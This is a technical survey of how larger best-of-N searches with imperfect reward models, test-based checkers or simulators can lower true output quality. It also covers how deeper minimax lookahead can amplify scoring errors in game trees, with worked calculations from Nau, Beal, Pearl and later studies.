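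A tighter bound is possible when answers are either right or wrong. Theorem 3.4 replaces the average ratio with the largest one, and the first term becomes R·e^(−N/C), which shrinks much faster as N grows. The best N is then of order C·ln(R/ε). When the target is the base model's own correct answers, all the ratios are equal, so C is still 10 and the formula gives 23 and 46 instead of 38 and 277. In the cookie example where 1% of answers fool the scorer, C is 3.3 and ε is about 0.1, so the formula gives 8, while accuracy peaks at N = 10. The formula omits constants, so this close agreement is partly luck.

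Either formula also requires an estimate of ε, which means first mapping the reward model's scores onto the scale of true quality. The bound holds for whichever increasing map gives the smallest error. But ε and C vary by prompt, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to know when more candidates start to hurt for an individual prompt.

### A worst case

Theorem 3.2 gives a matching lower bound. For any ε up to ¼ and almost any N, there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which best-of-N falls short by about √(N·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. For every N, there is also a problem on which the shortfall is at least about ε^(2/3). The upper bound therefore has the right dependence on ε for best-of-N in general, so the paper proposes a more cautious selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism.

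For a given N, such a loss occurs, for example, when one in every N answers is worse than the rest by ε√N and the scorer rates these bad answers slightly above the others. The scorer's root-mean-square error is then about ε. The N draws include at least one bad answer about 63% of the time, and best-of-N then picks a bad one, so it loses about 0.63·ε√N on average.

This example works because it was built for one particular number of candidates, N. A much smaller search rarely draws a bad answer, and a much larger one loses at most ε√N, where N is still the original number, however many candidates it draws. The theorem also allows a different problem for each N, so it does not show that quality on any single problem keeps falling in proportion to √N.

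With ordinary noise, meaning normal errors that are independent of quality, the previous section's limit on selection bias is 3.7ε at N = 1,000, far below the 31.6ε that the general bound allows. A larger search never lowers average quality under this kind of noise, so it can help with one scorer and hurt with another that has the same ε.

### Scorers that only pass or fail an answer

Software tests and many other checkers pass or fail each answer without ranking them, and people usually draw answers until one passes. Under this accept-or-reject rule from the previous section, accuracy on a problem cannot exceed the share of passing answers that are correct.

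In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine whether a program was really correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded every number down to an integer passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

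Weaker models more often wrote incorrect programs that passed the tests. For several of them, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. With these tests as the checker, those models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, however many attempts they made.

Extra attempts can lower the value to the user if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, even though they never lower accuracy on a single task. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and tried penalties from 0 to 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. More generally, the best number was often below 10, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough.

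The paper's appendix has a simple model that explains this, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the model solves them with probability 0.87 per attempt. On the remaining 42% the probability is 0.13. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An attempt on an easy task therefore fails the check with probability 0.13 × 0.75 = 0.0975, and an attempt on a hard task with probability 0.87 × 0.75 = 0.6525. Multiplying through gives the following, with a penalty of 1:

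| Attempt | Easy tasks still open | Hard tasks still open | Correct program passes | False positive passes | Value of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 42.0% | 55.9% | 11.0% | +0.449 |
| 2 | 5.7% | 27.4% | 8.5% | 6.1% | +0.023 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 17.9% | 2.8% | 3.9% | −0.011 |

All percentages are shares of the original tasks. Two attempts are best. Unlimited attempts would raise accuracy to 71.6%, but the other 28.4% of tasks would end in a false positive. The net value would be 0.432, which is less than the 0.449 from a single attempt. (The formula printed in the paper weights the chance of reaching each attempt by updated beliefs about difficulty instead of the original shares. This alters the totals but not the sign of any attempt's value, so the best number of attempts is the same.)

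Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. After two rejections, 97% of the tasks still open are hard. On a hard task, an attempt produces a correct program with probability 0.13 and a false positive with probability 0.87 × 0.25 = 0.2175. Continuing indefinitely is therefore worthwhile only if the penalty for a false positive is below 0.13/0.2175, or about 0.6. With a penalty of 2, one attempt is best. With a penalty above 5.1, even the first attempt has negative expected value.

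The best number of attempts is not always below 10. For Llama 3.1 70B the false positive rate rose steeply with the number of attempts, but for the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile at low penalties. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference. Their checker also used tests written by people, which real software projects often lack. Tests written by a language model might reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

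### How fast does quality fall in practice?

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier for school arithmetic, which raised accuracy up to about 400 candidates and then lowered it, located one turning point. Gao and colleagues went further and fitted a formula to the whole curve. They measured the amount of search by

d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N),

the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-N's answers and the base model's. With the base model's average set to zero, the gold score followed

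d·(α − β·d),

where α and β depend on the scorer. They chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it on new draws up to N = 60,000, where it continued to fit well.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with N, the peak is broad. If the peak is at N = 100, drawing 10 candidates loses 14% of the maximum gain, drawing 1,000 loses 8%, and drawing 10,000 loses 26%. The gain disappears entirely only at about five million candidates. Under this law, then, missing the best N by a factor of ten in either direction loses a modest share of the gain, though drawing more candidates also takes more computation.

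The worst-case theory allows quality to decline much faster than the law predicts. Between N = 100 and N = 10,000, the law's harmful term, β·d², grows by a factor of 2.3, while the theory's √N term grows by a factor of 10. The law cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that quality falls without limit. It also describes an average over many prompts, and quality on a single prompt can collapse much more quickly.

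Gao and colleagues used scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and both α and β changed smoothly with size. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Changing the base model had less effect on the turning point, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the search than the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d, and therefore at almost the same N.

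### The same candidates, different scorers

Huang and colleagues compare scorers more directly. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem with each base model and repeatedly drew subsets from this pool, so every scorer chose from the same pool of answers. The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy from a single draw to best-of-8,192, as a percentage of the base model's accuracy.

| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
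|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |

With OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, best-of-8,192 was worse than no search for every base model, and each loss was more than twice its standard error. Performance rose and then fell as N increased, so the loss relative to the best N was even larger. On the harder MATH problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 20% with OASST and more than doubled with Llama-RM.

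A positive entry in the table does not rule out an earlier peak, because the table compares only the two ends of each curve. In some combinations, though, accuracy rose all the way to 8,192 candidates. Huang and colleagues suggest that the answers in these cases were more like the training data of the scorer (ArmoRM, for example).

Theorem 3.1 does not explain these successes. At N = 8,192, with the constant set to 1, its second term exceeds the whole range of quality when ε is above 0.011. A scorer that completely misjudged one answer in 8,192 would have an ε of about that size.

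### When wrong answers have more variable scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* offers an account of why scorers differ. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and those of wrong answers with m₂ and s₂. For large N the two highest scores are roughly m₁ + s₁√(2 ln N) and m₂ + s₂√(2 ln N). If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the wrong ones catch up at

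N* = exp((m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²)).

This number is extremely sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1, N* is 7 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. It rises to about 3,000 at 1.25 and about 5 × 10²¹ at 1.1, which is more candidates than any search could draw.

N* is also a poor estimate of the best N when it is large. The paper describes it as a rough crossover scale, not the exact optimum. If half of all answers are right, solving the same model numerically gives a best N of about 5 in the first case, which is close to N*, and about 25 in the second. In the second case, accuracy falls from 74% at the best N to about 63% at N = 3,000, and someone who drew N* candidates would have drawn over a hundred times too many.

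A gain in accuracy at small N does not rule out a decline at larger N. Going from one draw to two changes accuracy by 2p(1 − p)(A − ½), where p is the share of right answers and A is the AUROC for that prompt. The second draw therefore helps whenever a right answer usually outscores a wrong one, even if the top-scoring answer is usually wrong at higher N.

To examine real scores, the paper applied six recent reward models to the answers that Brown and colleagues had collected, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a base model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers' scores often varied more, with one of the Skywork reward models as the main exception. The reversals found in some settings were particularly common with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. A high leaderboard rank evidently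 did not prevent them, since all six models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

In the robot experiment by Khattar and colleagues, unlike in these cases, the system searches repeatedly. It draws up to 75 candidate movements, executes the best-scoring one for five control steps, and then draws again. The simulator that scores the candidates has one of three deliberate faults: it adds random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, makes the simulated arm respond too weakly, or makes it respond too strongly.

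Performance on some individual tasks fell sharply as N increased. With position errors, completed handovers of a soda can fell from five in ten at N = 5 to one in ten at N = 75. With an arm that responded too strongly, safe completions on the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks fell from 17 in 50 at N = 30 to 7 in 50 at N = 50, then partly recovered at larger N. The researchers selected these examples after seeing the results. More repetitions weakened the obstacle result but supported their main example, the hardest tasks near a simulated human hand. With 18 runs of each task instead of ten, safe completions on those tasks still fell from 77% at N = 30 to 64% at N = 75.

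In both of the groups with an over-responsive arm, however, the average proxy score fell along with true quality. This cannot happen when each choice is made from the same growing set of candidates. In robot control, each choice changes the situation in which the next set is drawn, so a larger N also leads the robot into different situations. The falls in quality are real, but they are not clean examples of quality dropping while the proxy score rises. A frying-pan task gives a better example. Between N = 5 and N = 75, the average proxy score rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the score of the same movements in an accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

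In a separate analysis, Khattar and colleagues held the situations fixed and counted hidden violations, which are movements that broke a safety rule although the faulty simulator had predicted no violation. From saved sets of 75 candidates, they chose the best movement that looked safe, first among five candidates and then among more. With position errors, hidden violations rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with all 75. Part of this rise may be an artefact of which decisions were counted. The five-candidate count left out 268 decisions in which no movement looked safe, while the 75-candidate count included every decision, and the added ones may well have been more dangerous.

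The study also tested soft selection, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(b·score/σ), where σ is the typical spread of scores. When b is large, this method almost always picks the highest-scoring candidate, and when b = 0 it ignores the scores. The table compares ordinary best-of-75 with soft selection using the most successful of four values of b over all 60 tasks.

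| Fault | Best b | Safe completions | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

The gains of over four percentage points are only about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent, and the best b was chosen from the same runs used to measure its benefit. Two of the soft-selection results are better than the 49.8% that best-of-75 achieved with an accurate simulator, so protection against the simulator's faults cannot be the whole explanation. Even the accurate simulator predicts only five control steps ahead, and its score is a proxy for finishing the task safely. Softer selection may help with these limitations too, or the difference may be chance.

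### What separates the cases

In the GSM8K table, the sign of the effect varies with the scorer but not with the base model. This and the nearly constant peak in Gao and colleagues' experiment suggest that whether and when quality falls depends more on the scorer than on the base model. These results do not show which property of the scorer is responsible. OASST is smaller than the other three scorers, but the four also differ in their training data. The spread of scores among wrong answers is a more specific possible explanation, and it fits the theory because only the answers at the very top of the ranking matter in a large search.

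The best number of candidates also depends on how hard the prompt is. After the first few attempts, most false positives come from hard programming tasks, and the clearest drop in performance in the robot study is on the hardest tasks of their kind. Using a single N for all prompts is therefore a compromise, since a few draws are enough for easy prompts, but many draws may be either necessary or harmful for hard ones.

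The range of N also limits what an experiment can detect. A test up to N = 100 will usually miss a problem caused by one answer in 10,000, so a result showing no fall in output quality applies only to the tested range. This matters less to someone who never draws more candidates than the test did, if the prompts, base model and scorer stay the same.

A more accurate scorer usually supports a larger search, as the theory predicts, but the measured curves provide little evidence for the specific N it suggests. Testing the formula would require ε and C for each prompt, while most published curves average over hundreds of prompts. For a ranking scorer, a measured curve is therefore a better guide to N than the formula. For a pass/fail checker, using the table of attempts above requires only the checker's error rates, the mix of easy and hard tasks, and a judgment of how bad a wrong answer would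 be.

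## How deeper lookahead can add error: the minimax results

Best-of-N scores finished answers, but a chess or draughts program usually cannot play out every line it considers. Instead, it looks a few moves ahead, scores the unfinished positions it reaches, and works backwards to choose a move. Searching more here means looking further ahead, and a scoring error passes through several comparisons before it affects the choice. Around 1980, two researchers independently found that these comparisons can amplify errors, so looking further ahead can lead to worse moves.

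### Minimax

Suppose a player, Max, can play A or B, and the opponent, Min, has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions with scores of 4 and 6, and the replies to B lead to positions with scores of 1 and 9. High scores are good for Max, so Min will choose the lower score each time. That makes A worth 4 and B worth 1, so Max should play A even though both pairs average 5. Minimax applies the same reasoning at every level of a deeper tree.

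If the numbers at the bottom are final results of the game, minimax finds the best move against a perfect opponent. Abramson, in *Control Strategies for Two-Player Games* (1989), shows this for a game of Nim small enough for its whole tree to fit on a page. In chess, the bottom numbers are a scorer's estimates. If the scorer gives 7 to the position worth 1, B appears to be worth 7, so Max plays B and Min replies with the move that leads to that position. The same 6-point error on the position worth 9 would not have affected Max's choice.

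Abramson points out in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* that such a program computes the minimax of estimates, which differs from an estimate of the minimax value, partly because of selection bias. If two replies are equally good and their scores have independent standard normal errors, the lower score is on average 0.56 below the true value. One level further up, taking the maximum biases the value upward.

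None of this worried programmers much, because deeper search kept winning games. In *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees*, Nau (1979) reported nearly universal agreement that searching deeper improves decisions, but found only practical experience to support it and knew of no earlier theory. The belief is intuitive because a deeper search covers more of the game, but it still relies on a scorer that makes mistakes. Nau showed that in some trees these mistakes outweigh the benefit of looking further ahead, so deeper search makes decisions worse.

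### Nau's theorem

Nau proved the result in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) for a family of trees called G(m,n). There are no draws, so with perfect play every position is either won or lost for the player to move. Every position has m + n moves. In a won position, m of them keep the win and n lose it. In a lost position, every move loses. Nau calls the won positions critical nodes because they are the only ones where the choice of move matters.

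The scorer gives each position a whole number from 0 to some maximum. Its errors are independent and identically distributed, so a large error is equally likely at every position, and an error at one position doesn't change the chance of an error at another.

For almost every scorer of this kind, and for all but finitely many pairs of m and n, the probability of choosing a correct move at a critical node tends to

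m/(m + n)

as the search gets deeper. This is the success rate of someone who picks moves at random. ("Almost every" is needed because a perfect scorer, for example, never goes wrong.) Nau called such trees pathological. Levene and Fenner use the word for this convergence to random choice, while the broader term "search pathology" covers any case in which deeper or larger search makes decisions worse.

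The smallest tree, G(1,1), shows how this happens. Each won position has one winning move and one losing move. Suppose the scorer reports only "won" or "lost" and is wrong 10% of the time. Let W be the probability that a won position looks lost, and L the probability that a lost position looks won. Backing the values up by one level changes these to

L′ = 1 − (1 − W)²

W′ = L·(1 − W).

Both moves from a lost position lead to positions won for the opponent, so the lost position looks won if either is misjudged. A won position has one move that leaves the opponent lost and one that leaves the opponent winning. It looks lost only if both moves look bad, which happens when the first is misjudged and the second is judged correctly.

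If W and L both start at 0.1, then after one level L is 0.19 and W is 0.09. Repeating the calculation gives the decision quality at each depth, assuming the program breaks ties between moves at random.

| Search depth | Chance of the correct move | Chance that both moves tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 18% |
| 2 | 86% | 25% |
| 4 | 77% | 37% |
| 6 | 67% | 48% |
| 8 | 59% | 56% |
| 10 | 53% | 64% |

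The theorem holds because of the ties in the last column. As the search deepens, the moves at a critical node are increasingly likely to all receive the same backed-up value, and the program then has to choose among them at random.

### Why the values come to agree

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, gives a more general proof that explains the ties. Consider the highest score the scorer can return, and suppose that each position at the bottom of the search receives it independently with probability x. Let b be the branching factor, the number of moves at each position. The player who makes the last move of the search can reach a top score if any of the b final positions has one, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)^b. One level higher, the opponent wants to prevent this and fails only if all b moves allow it. After two levels, x has therefore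 become

(1 − (1 − x)^b)^b.

With b = 2 and x = 50%, successive pairs of levels give 56%, 65%, 77%, 90%, 98% and 99.9%. If x starts below 38.2%, it shrinks towards zero instead. Each pair of minimax levels thus pushes any probability above or below this threshold towards 100% or 0% respectively, and after enough levels the result retains almost no information about the individual positions at the bottom.

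With b moves per position, the threshold is the solution of (1 − x)^b = x. It falls to 16.5% for ten moves and 5.6% for fifty, so it is easier to exceed when each position has more moves. The 1983 theorem drops the requirements that errors be identically distributed and fully independent. It requires only that every position, good or bad, has some fixed minimum probability of receiving the top score, whatever scores the other positions at its level receive. If that minimum exceeds the threshold, the probability that all moves tie tends to 1. A minimum of 10% is enough once each position has 22 moves.

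G(2,1), in which each won position has two winning moves and one losing move, is one of the exceptions the 1980 theorem allows. With the same 10% error rate, the chance of a correct move there rises from 96.0% at depth 1 to 98.6% at depth 5. A won position looks lost only if the scorer misjudges both winning moves, so small errors are roughly squared at won positions. They roughly triple at lost positions, where any of three replies can be misjudged, but for small errors the squaring has the larger effect. In much wider trees, a lost position almost always has some misjudged reply, so the squaring no longer keeps errors down. In G(1,1) there is no squaring, and small errors double every two levels.

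An extra winning move can be enough to reverse the effect of depth. A scorer's error rate doesn't determine whether deeper search helps, even when its errors are independent.

### Beal's calculation

Donald Beal, a chess programmer, had hoped to show how much minimax reduces error and found that it increased it. The analysis dates from 1980 and reappears in Beal (1999), *The Nature of Minimax Search*. Beal's tree also has b moves at every position and only wins and losses, but the number of winning moves varies. Wins and losses are scattered at random, with the same share k of positions lost for the player to move at every level. A position is lost when all b moves lead to positions won for the opponent, so

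k = (1 − k)^b.

For b = 2 this gives k = 0.382. Of the won positions, 76.4% have one winning move and 23.6% have two.

Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, sets out exact recurrences for trees like this one. With W and L as before and b = 2, they become

L′ = 1 − (1 − W)²

W′ = 0.764·L·(1 − W) + 0.236·L².

The rule for lost positions is the same as in G(1,1). The rule for won positions has a second term for positions with two winning moves, which look lost only if the scorer misjudges both moves.

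If 10% of the scores at the bottom of the tree are wrong, one level of minimax raises the error at lost positions to 1 − 0.9² = 19.0% and lowers it at won positions to 0.764 × 0.09 + 0.236 × 0.01 = 7.1%. Since 38.2% of positions are lost and 61.8% are won, the average error is 11.7%.

| Levels backed up | Lost positions misjudged | Won positions misjudged | All positions misjudged | Wrong move chosen |
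|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 18.0% |

After ten levels the average error is 39%, slightly worse than the 38% error rate you would get by calling every position a win without looking at the board.

The errors at won and lost positions rise alternately, because each level's won positions depend on lost positions below them and vice versa. With two moves per position and small errors, one level doubles the error passed to lost positions and multiplies the error passed to won positions by 0.764. Two levels multiply both by 1.53, or about 1.24 per level. Beal's general formula for the growth per level with b moves per position is b·k/(1 − k), which is 1.62 for five moves, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty. For very large b, this factor grows like the logarithm of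 b.

Beal raised the objection that a game program could misjudge many positions and still choose good moves if it compared them correctly. The last column of the table addresses this by giving the chance of a wrong choice when one of two moves wins, the other loses, and each resulting position has a value backed up through the stated number of levels. Luštrek shows that this chance is ½(L + W). It rises with every level in the table, so in this case deeper search also makes the program more likely to choose the wrong move.

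Beal listed other possible explanations for the conflict with experience, including errors that depend on the true values, true values that are not scattered at random, and the restriction to two values. Each would be a fault in the model's assumptions. The arithmetic is sound, so anyone who thinks deeper search helps in a particular tree needs to say which assumption that tree breaks.

### How much more accurate must the deeper scores be?

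The minimax results may depend on the assumption that the scorer is equally accurate everywhere. Positions further ahead are closer to the end of the game and may be easier to judge. If so, a deeper search starts from more accurate scores, but it helps only if accuracy improves fast enough to offset the error added by each extra level of minimax.

In Beal's model with small errors and two moves per position, each extra level of search multiplies the error by 1.24, so the scorer's error rate has to fall by 19% per level for deeper search to break even. With ten moves it has to fall by 49%, and with twenty by 58%.

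The computer scientist Judea Pearl analysed the same question in 1983. According to Nau's summary, for a certain class of games and a wide range of scorers, the error must fall by more than 50% at each level to avoid pathology. For example, a scorer that was wrong 20% of the time at one depth would have to be wrong less than 10% of the time one move later, less than 5% after two moves, and less than about 0.6% after five. Pearl found that the condition no longer applies if some lines of play end early, because the scores of finished games contain no error.

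### A game in which it happens

Both models rely on assumed errors, so it was unclear whether any actual game with a sensible scorer would behave this way. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) found one that did, later known as the P-game, or board splitting. Pearl had invented it to study the efficiency of search algorithms.

The board is a square grid filled at random with ones and zeros. The first player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half. The second player cuts what remains horizontally and discards one half. They continue until a single square is left, and whoever moved last wins if it contains a one. Each square is a one with probability 0.382, the threshold from the earlier calculation. On a large board, the last player would almost always have a forced win if the probability were higher, and the opponent would if it were lower.

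Nau's scorer counts the ones on the board. More ones make a win for the last player more likely, but their arrangement matters too. For example, a two-by-two board with two ones scores 2 wherever the ones are. If they are in the same column, the first player keeps the other column and wins. If they are on a diagonal, each column contains a one, so the last player wins.

Nau calculated how often minimax with this scorer finds the winning move when exactly one of the two moves wins. With twelve moves left, the results were:

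| Search depth | Chance of the correct move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% |
| 4 | 61.1% |
| 7 | 59.9% |
| 8 | 58.5% |
| 9 | 59.5% |
| 10 | 51.7% |
| 11 | 100% |

Searching ten moves ahead was hardly better than chance, but searching eleven was perfect. At depth 10 the scorer evaluates boards of four squares, so it can return only five different counts, and boards can easily tie. At depth 11 each board has two squares and the last player is about to choose between them, so the count is enough to determine who wins.

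The scorer improves steadily towards the end of the game. Without further lookahead, it chooses correctly 59% of the time with fifteen moves left, 63% with twelve and 95% with three. Each deeper search in the table therefore used better scores than the one before, yet decisions still got worse up to depth 10. Simulations of 3,200 random boards for each length of game agreed with the calculated probabilities to within 4%.

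In games with two choices per move, accuracy tended to rise with search depth when seven or fewer moves were left. Nau's 1983 simulations then varied the number of pieces into which each player divides the board. With six moves left, searching to depth 4 instead of depth 1 raised accuracy from 80.9% to 83.3% with two pieces, but lowered it from 61.9% to 56.5% with six pieces. This fits the prediction that wider trees are more prone to pathology, although the P-game does not meet every condition of the 1983 theorem. For instance, the counting scorer can never give its top score to a board that the last player has lost, because such a board must contain a zero.

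Making worse individual decisions doesn't necessarily lose a player many games, because the opponent also has to exploit the mistakes. Abramson had programs play whole games, with one player looking only at the next move and the other looking further ahead. On sufficiently large boards, looking further ahead led to fewer wins at some depths.

### Random choice is not overoptimisation

In all these results, decisions are exact when search reaches the end of the game, because minimax then works with true outcomes, as in the last row of the P-game table. The theorems show that decisions do not necessarily improve steadily as search approaches that depth. A program that can search only ten levels of a twelve-level game may do better searching one, and its results at depths 1 to 10 would not show that searching to depth 11 makes its decisions exact.

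The failure also differs from the reversal in best-of-N, where true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In a minimax tree, Min's choices lower the value as often as Max's raise it. In the G(1,1) example, the probability that the starting position looks won goes up and down with depth, partly depending on which player moves last in the search. It is 91% at depth 1, 42% at depth 10 and 85% at depth 11.

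The worst outcomes also differ. In Nau's analysis, the choice of move approaches random as the search deepens, because the backed-up values stop carrying information about the moves. Best-of-N can do much worse than a random draw if the scorer gives high scores to a particular kind of wrong answer, as in the cookie example. Nau's errors don't favor bad moves in this way. They are independent noise that, with a suitable distribution, could never make best-of-N worse on average. They make deeper search worse only because minimax alternates between taking the maximum and the minimum.

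Researchers disagreed from the start about how far the theorems apply to ordinary games. Pearl considered it an established fact that deeper search amplifies error, and thought other processes merely hide this in practice. Kaindl, in *Minimaxing* (1988), replied that pathology comes from the models' assumptions, above all that positions only a move or two apart are independent. The theorems cannot settle this dispute because they assume that independence, and in chess a single move leaves most of the board unchanged.

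## What protects deep search in real games

In chess, strong positions usually lead to other strong positions, which may be why chess programs don't show the pathology. Nau tested this idea on the board-splitting game by placing the ones and zeros on the board differently.

### Related positions with related values

In the original game, each square's value is random and independent of the others. Nau's "incremental" version assigns +1 or −1, with equal probability, to every move in the game tree. A position's strength is the sum of these numbers along the path to it, and a square contains a one if its sum is positive. The moves, the rule for winning and the scorer, which counts ones, stay the same. Neighbouring squares share most of their path, so their sums are close, and some regions of the board are full of ones while others have few. The game therefore has high local similarity, meaning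 that nearby positions have similar true values.

With fourteen moves left, the chance of finding the winning move when only one of two moves wins was:

| Search depth | Original game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

The two columns differ in similarity, but the same scorer is also far more accurate at depth 1 in the incremental game. Depth also helps in the original game when the scorer is about as accurate as that. With five moves left in the original game, accuracy rises from 84.9% at depth 1 to 89.3% at depth 3. Some of the improvement in the incremental game may therefore come from more accurate scores.

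There is nevertheless a good reason for similarity to help. Suppose each position has b moves and the scorer makes rare, independent errors about who is winning. As in the earlier trees, one level of minimax multiplies the error by about b at lost positions, leaves it about the same at won positions with exactly one winning move, and almost removes it at won positions with spare winning moves. Let u be the share of won positions with exactly one winning move. Two levels of minimax then multiply small errors by about

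b·u.

In Beal's random tree with two moves per position, u is 0.764, and multiplying it by two gives 1.53, the same error growth as before. Errors shrink once u falls below 1/b, which is a half for two moves and a tenth for ten. Similarity between neighbouring positions lowers u because they tend to be won or lost together, so a won position is more likely to have more than one winning move.

Lost positions have no such protection, so each level of search adds error there. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) conclude in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that every game both players can win has locally pathological parts. Every move from a lost position loses, though, so the extra error does harm only if it affects an earlier decision.

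### Similar values or similar errors?

Similar true values are easy to confuse with similar scoring errors. Suppose a chess scorer overrates every position in which White has two bishops. Related positions then have similar errors, whether or not their true values are similar.

If the scorer always misjudges all b replies to a lost position together, they no longer provide b separate chances of a mistake, so the error stops multiplying. But spare winning moves no longer help correct errors, because the scorer misjudges them together too. Shared errors also do little harm to the choice of move, since an error common to all the options leaves their order unchanged.

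Related true values are hard to tell apart from shared errors. For example, Luštrek compared the scores of 450,000 positions that the chess program Crafty visited during a game with the scores one move later. The differences cluster around zero in a roughly bell-shaped curve. Because Crafty's scorer produced both sets of scores, either related true values or shared errors could produce this pattern.

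Pearl accepted that strong similarity would remove the pathology but doubted that chess has enough of it. *Search Versus Knowledge*, by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, reports that he doubted this because a sufficiently bad move can ruin almost any position.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) provides some support for this view. It uses deep searches by the chess engine Stockfish to judge who was winning in four samples of about 20,000 chess positions. For each position won for the player to move, the paper sets aside one winning move and calculates the share of the remaining moves that throw away the win, called the critical rate. This rate was above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions.

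That figure probably overstates how unforgiving chess is. The calculation ignores draws and uses only the sign of Stockfish's evaluation, so a slight inaccuracy in a nearly equal position can count as turning a win into a loss. Also, a critical rate of 0.9 in a position with 31 moves still leaves four winning moves, while the product b·u depends on how often exactly one move wins.

### Games that are decided early

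Pearl thought that depth helps in real games because many lines of play end early, often after a blunder. A deeper search reaches more of these "traps", and the reliable values at and just before them can offset the error that minimax adds.

The share of traps needed to stop errors from growing depends on the number of moves per position. Suppose a share t of the positions at every level are finished games, with wins and losses in the same proportion as elsewhere. These positions contribute no error, so each level multiplies small errors by 1 − t times the usual factor. In Beal's tree, the usual factor is 1.24 for two moves per position and 1.97 for ten, so errors stop growing when about 19% of positions are finished in the first case and 49% in the second. A smaller share slows the growth without stopping it.

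Abramson pointed out that an unfinished position can have this effect if the scorer recognises that one player can force a win. In board splitting, a row of ones guarantees a win for the player who cuts horizontally, since that player can keep the row until the end. A column of zeros does the same for the opponent. A diagonal of ones also guarantees a win for the horizontal cutter, because that player moves second. Counting ones misses these patterns and can give a higher score to a board with more ones in worse places.

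Abramson added the three patterns to the scorer and compared it with the original in whole games, playing 100 random games at each search depth. The experiments covered three combinations of branching factor and game length for each scorer. In every case where the original scorer led to pathology, the improved scorer did not. In a small game where deeper search already helped with the original scorer, a player who could see ten of the game's twelve levels won 66 of 100 games with that scorer and 90 with the improved one.

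With 100 games, chance alone can easily change a result by five wins, so the experiment could have missed modest pathology. The three patterns also favor the horizontal cutter. Still, the experiment shows that changing the scorer can remove pathology while the game tree stays the same. In a second paper, *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, Abramson (1985) reports that the improved scorer recognised fewer early wins than Pearl's theory requires, so Pearl's condition is evidently stricter than necessary, at least in this game.

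### Positions that become clearer further ahead

The programming experts whom Nau consulted disagreed with the explanation that chess scorers become more accurate towards the end of the game, and scorers of the time were notoriously poor at endgames. But a scorer can misjudge the winner less often at greater depths without becoming any more precise.

Suppose the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point at every depth. If White's true advantage is half a point, the scorer favors the wrong side 31% of the time. If the advantage is three points, that happens about once in 700 positions. The scorer therefore favors the right side more reliably as the true advantage grows, even though the noise stays the same.

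Luštrek, Bratko and Gams built a version of Beal's tree that uses real numbers instead of wins and losses but keeps the values of nearby positions independent. Repeatedly taking maxima and minima removes extreme values, so true values near the top of the tree lie close to the boundary between winning and losing, while values further down vary more. Luštrek reports in *Pathology in heuristic search* that this model is not pathological. When the researchers converted its values into wins and losses, the error rate fell with depth fast enough to offset the amplification that Beal found. On this account, Beal was wrong to assume a constant error rate, and real games do not need local similarity to avoid pathology.

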